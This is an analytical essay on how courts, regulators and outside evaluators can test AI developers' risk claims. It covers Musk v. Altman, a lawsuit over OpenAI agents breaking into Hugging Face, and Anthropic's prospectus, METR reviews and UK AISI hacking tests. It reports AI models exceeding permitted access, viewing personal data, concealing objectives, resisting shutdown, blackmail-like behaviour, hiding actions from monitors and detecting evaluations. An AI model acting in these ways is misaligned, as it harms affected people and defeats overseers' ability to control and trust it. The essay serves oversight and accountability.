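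The most revealing document about sincerity is a November 2017 diary entry by Brockman that has little to do with catastrophe. He wrote about telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to remaining a non-profit, and said that if it became a business three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI says Musk's side took the diary out of context. Still, the entry is about the best evidence an investigator could hope for, because it shows someone considering, at the time, whether a statement would be false. Reporters have not described a similar note about a warning of extinction.

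Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 covers the board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. He confirmed that he had sent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI might collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. That suggests at least one director put the mission ahead of the company's survival. The memo is weaker evidence about Altman, because Sutskever testified that much of it came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it with the others involved.

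The judge limited what the trial could reveal about AI risk. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The legal claims concerned a charity's promises, so neither side needed to ask executives how likely they thought a catastrophe was or what evidence they had.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors had deliberated for about two hours. They did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, and Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW. The public still got the documents, and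 would have got far fewer if the two sides had settled early.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI used the same case to demand documents from groups that had criticised it. In a federal lawsuit, a party's lawyer can subpoena people outside the case without first asking a judge. A recipient who objects in writing need not comply unless a judge orders it.

The advocacy group Encode had filed a brief, which Law360 lists among the court papers, supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, as well as his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI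 employees. One request covered documents about SB 53, a bill that Encode supported and the legislature was still debating.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, received a similar demand at home in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would gladly have told the company that Musk was not funding him if it had simply asked. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas.

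Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was behind Encode after Encode took Musk's side in court. That was a fair question, since Musk owned a competing AI company and a judge might give less weight to a brief he had paid for. But OpenAI could have answered it with a few requests about Encode's funding. It is much harder to see how messages to legislators about SB 53 would have helped OpenAI defend itself against Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

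Calvin objected and refused to hand over his private messages, and he said OpenAI never replied. OpenAI has not published any evidence that Musk paid for Encode's brief or the Midas Project's work. Johnston said insurers refused to cover his organisation because of the subpoena it had received.

The power to demand documents therefore also burdens the people who question developers. The cost of a subpoena is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a group with a handful of staff may have to stop work to find a lawyer. Many public accusations against AI companies, including the Midas Project's complaint under SB 53, come from groups this small. Former employees may also stop talking to watchdogs if a developer can obtain their messages.

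Judges can limit the damage. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let opponents of a California ballot measure obtain its sponsors' internal campaign messages, because the First Amendment protects people who organise politically. Encode could have made a similar argument about its internal messages on SB 53, though less easily about messages to legislators, but it would have had to pay for legal help to do so.

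### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion

On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant", all in breach of California's computer crime law (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

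LASST relies on a California law, in force since January, that prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI can still argue that it did not act knowingly. But LASST alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

That dispute makes OpenAI's internal warnings directly relevant. LASST could request the messages staff exchanged about the alert of 27 June, demand the logs that OpenAI did not give to Casar, and take sworn testimony from the people on call. If anyone at OpenAI had estimated the chance that an agent would escape during a hacking test, that estimate would help show what the company expected. A judge would probably refuse a request for an estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2036, because it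 would not help show this.

LASST must first show that it has the right to sue. The computer crime law gives that right to the owner or lessee of an affected computer who suffers a loss, and the affected computers belonged to Hugging Face. California's unfair competition law lets other people sue over a breach of a different statute, but only if they lost money or property themselves. The ban on blaming an autonomous AI also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". LASST might argue that it spent money responding to the intrusion, but OpenAI would reply that LASST chose to spend that money.

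In California a plaintiff can demand documents from ten days after serving the complaint, so LASST might get some before a judge decides whether the case may proceed. By early December there were no reports of a ruling. California appears to have joined the states suing OpenAI, judging by a post of 16 November in which Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed a suit by the state. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reproduces the post.

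### Why Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks even if no one sues or subpoenas it. Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after it sold 980 million of them at $83 each.

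The Securities Act of 1933 requires such a filing so that buyers know roughly what the seller knows. SEC rules require the company to discuss the material risks of the investment, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable investor. SEC staff review the document and ask questions, but they do not vouch for its accuracy. Anthropic had to print on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

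The threat of liability is supposed to deter false or misleading statements in the filing. A deliberate falsehood is a crime, and under section 11 of the Act, investors can sue over a false statement of material fact, or an omission that makes a statement misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

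A company can also be liable for an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an opinion in a registration statement is false if the speaker does not hold it. It can also mislead if the company leaves out facts that a reasonable investor would expect to know about how the company formed the opinion. If Anthropic had told investors that it believed its safeguards were adequate, a court could ask whether its executives believed this and what testing they had done, without having to decide whether the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

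Section 11 compensates investors only for a fall below the $83 offering price, so they would recover nothing by suing while the shares trade above it. Federal law also halts discovery in most shareholder suits in federal court until the judge decides whether the complaint can proceed. Investors therefore need evidence from another source, such as a former employee or a METR report, before they can demand Anthropic's files.

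### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. The sentence on catastrophe is more cautious than Anthropic's staff have been elsewhere. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders, and adds that advanced AI could pose existential risks if developers do not use appropriate safeguards. It does not name the people concerned or give a probability. Hubinger gave a figure and spoke for his colleagues as well as himself, and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

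Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". This counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to raise money, since it was more restrained when it was selling shares. But lawyers would have toned down the language whether or not executives were afraid.

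Anthropic was more specific about its current models, telling investors that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also reported behaviour resembling blackmail and attempts to resist being shut down. Internal test results could confirm or contradict these statements and help answer the European Commission's question about whether new models are harder to monitor.

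In the filing, Anthropic also disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. METR may be able to check this assurance in its own investigation.

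### Why risk factors are broad and defensive

Investors can sue a company that leaves out a risk but seldom have a claim against one that lists too many. Judges also tend to protect forecasts that come with specific warnings, so a long list of dangers works as a defence. Congress gave public companies extra protection for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings, so careful warnings are more valuable in those offerings.

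Companies also risk being sued if they describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for saying that users' data might be misused when, the investors said, the company knew that it already had been. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to report its summer incidents alongside its warnings about what models might do.

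The risk factors in a share offering describe financial risks to investors. Anthropic warned that a serious accident with any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It did not have to estimate how many people a catastrophe might kill. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

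The State of AI, a newsletter, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" until officers and directors had to sign a document about it. The argument is more convincing for assurances than for warnings. Signing made it legally risky to claim that a safeguard works, but mentioning extinction still carried little legal risk because investors are unlikely to win damages over a disaster that did not happen.

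An investigator can learn most from the filing by comparing it with what Anthropic tells other audiences. Amodei said at the opening bell that the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. Anthropic had warned investors that capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. Amodei's promise and these warnings can both be honest, because a company may intend to wait for safety and still fear that competition will prevent it. Board papers on how long Anthropic would delay a release, and what it would sacrifice to do so, would show how firm the promise is.

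According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Amodei on 27 October whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities, and requested an answer by 3 November. As a member of the minority party, she could not compel him to answer, and the share sale went ahead.

The SEC's procedures may reveal more. A company that files confidentially must publish its earlier drafts before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic submitted its first draft on 1 June, weeks before it discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computers. Comparing that draft with the October version would show how the discovery changed what Anthropic told investors. The SEC also publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers, normally at least 20 business days after the offering takes effect, so Anthropic's would appear in mid-December at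 the earliest.

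## What documents leave untested and what access to the model adds

Suppose a company kept good records and turned over to an investigator every document behind an executive's public statement that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

### An invented case: the files behind a 10% forecast

The findings and figures in this example are invented. The files contain:

- test results, including a test in which a new model hid forbidden actions from the company's monitoring software in 30 of 100 trials;
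- internal forecasts, in which 12 employees put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1% to 40%;
- a staff survey, in which 45% of those who replied put it at 10% or more;
- a confidential board paper, in which the executive asks for $300 million to prepare for losing control of a model and uses 10% as the planning figure.

The board paper is the best evidence of sincerity, and an investigator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should count. The investigator multiplies the prior odds that a claim is true by the probability of finding such a paper if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

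Before opening the files, the investigator thinks the executive is as likely to believe the 10% figure as not. The chance of having written such a paper is 40% for an executive who believes the figure. It is 4% for one who doesn't, because few people ask their board for $300 million to deal with a danger they have made up. Finding the paper therefore multiplies the odds of belief by 10, from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%.

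The investigator also starts with a 5% belief that AI will cause extinction. If it will, the company's staff have probably seen slightly more alarming evidence by now, which makes the paper slightly more likely. Its probability is 26% if AI will cause extinction and 22% if it won't, a ratio of only about 1.2.

| Claim | Belief before | Chance of the paper if the claim is true | Chance of the paper if it is false | Belief after |
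|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive believes the 10% figure | 50% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| AI will cause human extinction | 5% | 26% | 22% | 6% |

Other investigators would choose different numbers, but most would put the second ratio close to 1, because the executive can't see the future and would have written much the same paper either way.

Suppose an investigator gives the extinction forecast a 5% chance of being right. If a test result is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't, that chance rises to 9.5%, provided the test was sound. But if a faulty scoring program counted harmless actions as hidden ones, the result is equally likely in either world and the chance goes back to 5%. The record may not reveal the fault, so somebody has to run the test again.

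The survey and the forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem, because colleagues' opinions are not independent. A survey's design can also limit what it shows. In a section on the risks of automating AI research, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People also misjudge their own experience. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them by 19%.

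The internal forecasts would be more useful if they included short-range predictions that can now be checked. An employee who correctly predicted in 2024 what models would be able to do in 2026 deserves more attention than one who got it wrong, although correctly predicting two years of progress is weak evidence of being right about extinction.

### Why outsiders struggle to check test results

How well a model scores depends heavily on how testers prompt and equip it. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tests with a small token budget can truthfully record a reassuring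 score that an attacker using more tokens would beat, and an investigator who has only the score would not know this.

Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and ordinary use and asked which came from tests. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

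Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In 2025, Anthropic tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with being in a test, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. That experiment required access to the model's internal activity, which a transcript does not provide. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude models did in the intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July. A test record can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would be in use.

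The volume of records is another obstacle. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts after it found its fourth incident. Reading them at one per minute would take eight million hours, or a year's work for about 4,000 people. Investigators would have to use AI to do most of the reading, then check for what it had missed. They might also have to decide whether to trust a developer's model to search for evidence against that developer or a competitor.

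Few agencies have people who could do this. In June OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate every frontier model before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. She adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI has begun to improve itself. Most extinction forecasts depend on these two risks, and more staff would not solve the problem of measuring them.

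### A government test of Anthropic's claims about hacking

Government testers can already check some narrower claims. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics thought this sounded like advertising. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the model from Anthropic, published its own test results within a week.

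The institute first gave the model isolated puzzles that required breaking into a system to find hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. The institute then told it to take over a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

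These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself. The simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target. These exercises also did not test Anthropic's boldest claim, that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

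The test still gave the institute results that no subpoena could have produced, because they came from tasks that Anthropic had not designed. Anthropic's files would have shown that its staff believed the model was dangerous and what tests they had run. A similar test with many copies of a model working together would be a reasonable way to examine Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents.

CAISI has tested safeguards in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that, combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later described the work publicly.

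The companies gave all of this access voluntarily. Neither the British institute nor CAISI had the legal power to demand it, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could have declined.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Testing a finished model would not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, because it began during an evaluation before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo hopes to be one of the evaluators it recommends, which calls for some caution, but OpenAI's own report supports the argument. The people on call on 27 June saw a warning and let the run continue, and no test of the model would have revealed that.

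Anthropic gave METR this deeper kind of access in October. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with the consulting firm, says embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to employees.

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then, and its reviews have become more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that two Claude models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic put that risk at very low but not negligible. METR thought the exercise was a good step, but warned that its methods "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR (2026) found in March that the evidence in a later sabotage report was generally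 clear.

In May, METR concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the weak survey, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. The case also rested largely on evidence that METR described as non-public, including internal tests and monitoring, so a member of the public could not have found the weak points by checking the underlying results.

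METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, because it thought the models had plausibly crossed it already. An investigator who had read the review would know to ask for the messages in which staff discussed that threshold.

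Access did not remove all doubt when METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain.

METR's warning about gaming is the best argument for combining access with legal powers. A company that hides a transcript from METR may lose METR's goodwill or breach a contract, but hiding it from the FTC after receiving a demand for it could be a crime.

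### Who would choose the tester and what it could see

METR depends on the company it is examining to give it access. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw the access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties. They don't show that its findings are wrong, and it has published several that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to decline the work.

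Three proposals would give outsiders a firmer position, although only one of them is a bill before Congress.

| Proposal | Who chooses the tester | What the tester may see | Who receives the findings | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Code, training data, weights and design details, on request | The developer; Congress gets a yearly plan based on the results | No vote in committee |
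| Amodei's evaluators inside companies | The company, in Anthropic's voluntary version | Roughly what an employee can see | The public, after the company's redactions | Voluntary at Anthropic; proposed as law |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | Controls on the company's models | A committee of the company's board | Voluntary; companies to hire auditors by 31 December |

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to join an Energy Department testing programme. The duty begins when a developer takes steps to start training, so it could reach an internal prototype like the one that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that refused could not release the model and would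 face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill does not require a model to pass, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done terribly, unless Congress or an agency used some other power to stop it. The bill's purpose is to have the department collect data on how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", including loss of control, and help Congress judge whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. No other American proposal described here comes as close to an official inquiry into the extinction forecasts. But the bill defines loss of control so broadly that a model which merely disobeys an instruction would count, and the frequency of such minor failures would be weak evidence about extinction.

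Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who thinks that testing before release is important "but it is not enough", and wants developers to report incidents afterwards as well. The bill's computing threshold, like California's, could miss dangerous models. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the bill went to committee on the day the senators introduced it, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January. The idea may outlast the bill, because a much longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office contains a title on AI testing with nearly identical section headings.

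*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, one of which would put evaluators inside the companies. In September, Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's present arrangement lacks the independence of bank supervisors, who work for the government and whom the bank can't choose or dismiss.

Bank supervision also shows that oversight may not inform the public, since American supervisors keep their findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, which depositors learned about only after the Federal Reserve published a review the following month. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

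The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September asks for less. It says each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, and they aim to hold a first board review by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They have set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

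An auditor whom the company selects and pays may miss serious problems. After Facebook settled a privacy case with the FTC in 2012, it had to hire an outside assessor every two years. PwC's assessment for 2015 to 2017 found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although Facebook learned during that period that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. Auditors of AI companies would have less guidance than PwC had. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic presents this as building capacity, but it also gives Accenture a large stake in keeping the relationship friendly.

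The same word can also cover very different amounts of access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The terms may still satisfy the accord.

Government could run the tests itself, as the European Commission already has the power to do. Fatima Faisal Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a profession of private assessors.

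Existing law gives litigants a limited way to test models. Federal and California discovery rules let a party test or sample relevant electronic material as well as read it. If the lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology survives, the group could ask to have an expert run the OpenAI models involved in the intrusion. OpenAI would object to the burden and the danger, and a judge might allow only a few supervised experiments. The FTC could obtain more lasting access through a settlement, as it did with Facebook, and could insist on approving the assessor. It could also demand the reports of the accord's auditors, since the companies will have them.

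### Evidence that would help attackers

Some of the best evidence that a model is dangerous could itself help someone cause harm. A full record of a successful test may contain a working method for breaking into a hospital or the steps for making a pathogen more infectious. Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards. Investigators therefore can't always publish what they find, and they may be wise not to hold it at all. The three common ways of handling such material all require the public to take something on trust.

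In a closed review, an outsider reads the confidential evidence and publishes conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for this approach: some information would help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons deserve different treatment because few people would want a company to publish instructions for a weapon, but commercial secrecy also protects the company from comparison with its competitors.

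The second reason has already kept important evidence from the public. Anthropic cut from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was withholding information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a sincere safety reason as well as a commercial one, because faster rivals would make the race more dangerous. Readers can't judge for themselves, but they know about the cuts because METR's terms let it reveal whether the company removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anyone who doubts METR's independence will still find the report less convincing than one that includes the data.

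In classified testing, officials with security clearances test the model on government premises, using knowledge that the developer may not legally possess. This is sometimes the only sensible method. For example, a company can't easily check its model's answer about a nuclear weapon, because the correct answer is secret. Anthropic worked with the US nuclear security agency on this problem and reported in 2025 that the resulting filter distinguished dangerous from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy in early tests.

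The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would rely heavily on classified tests. It calls for outside assessments and blind evaluations where feasible, to make the tests more credible. Independent scientists still could not repeat the work, and a government could hide a mistake or a result that embarrassed a company it favoured. Members of Congress could ask to see the details, but voters would have to rely on what those members told them. Fatima Faisal Khan also warns that agencies don't yet have workable arrangements for sharing classified information with the people who test models.

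The easiest method is a redacted summary, in which the company writes a full report and publishes it with passages removed. Companies already do this under California's SB 53. Fatima Faisal Khan objects that trade secrets and security are categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything", and that an annual audit of whether a company followed its own framework would not check what the company had cut. She recommends that a regulator hold the complete version and that someone outside the company settle disputes over redactions. METR performed part of this role informally in its March review, when it read the unredacted sabotage report and commented on the cuts in the public version.

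Investigators can often publish the result of a test without the method. Reporting that a filter stopped 92 of 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon gives attackers very little if the 8 successful prompts stay secret, and it lets customers compare the result with the company's advertising. If the developer can fix the flaw, the method can be published later, as with ChatGPT Agent. Evidence about loss of control is harder to release on that schedule. If a model has learned to evade its monitoring software, the developer may not have a fix, and the next model could learn the method from the published account.
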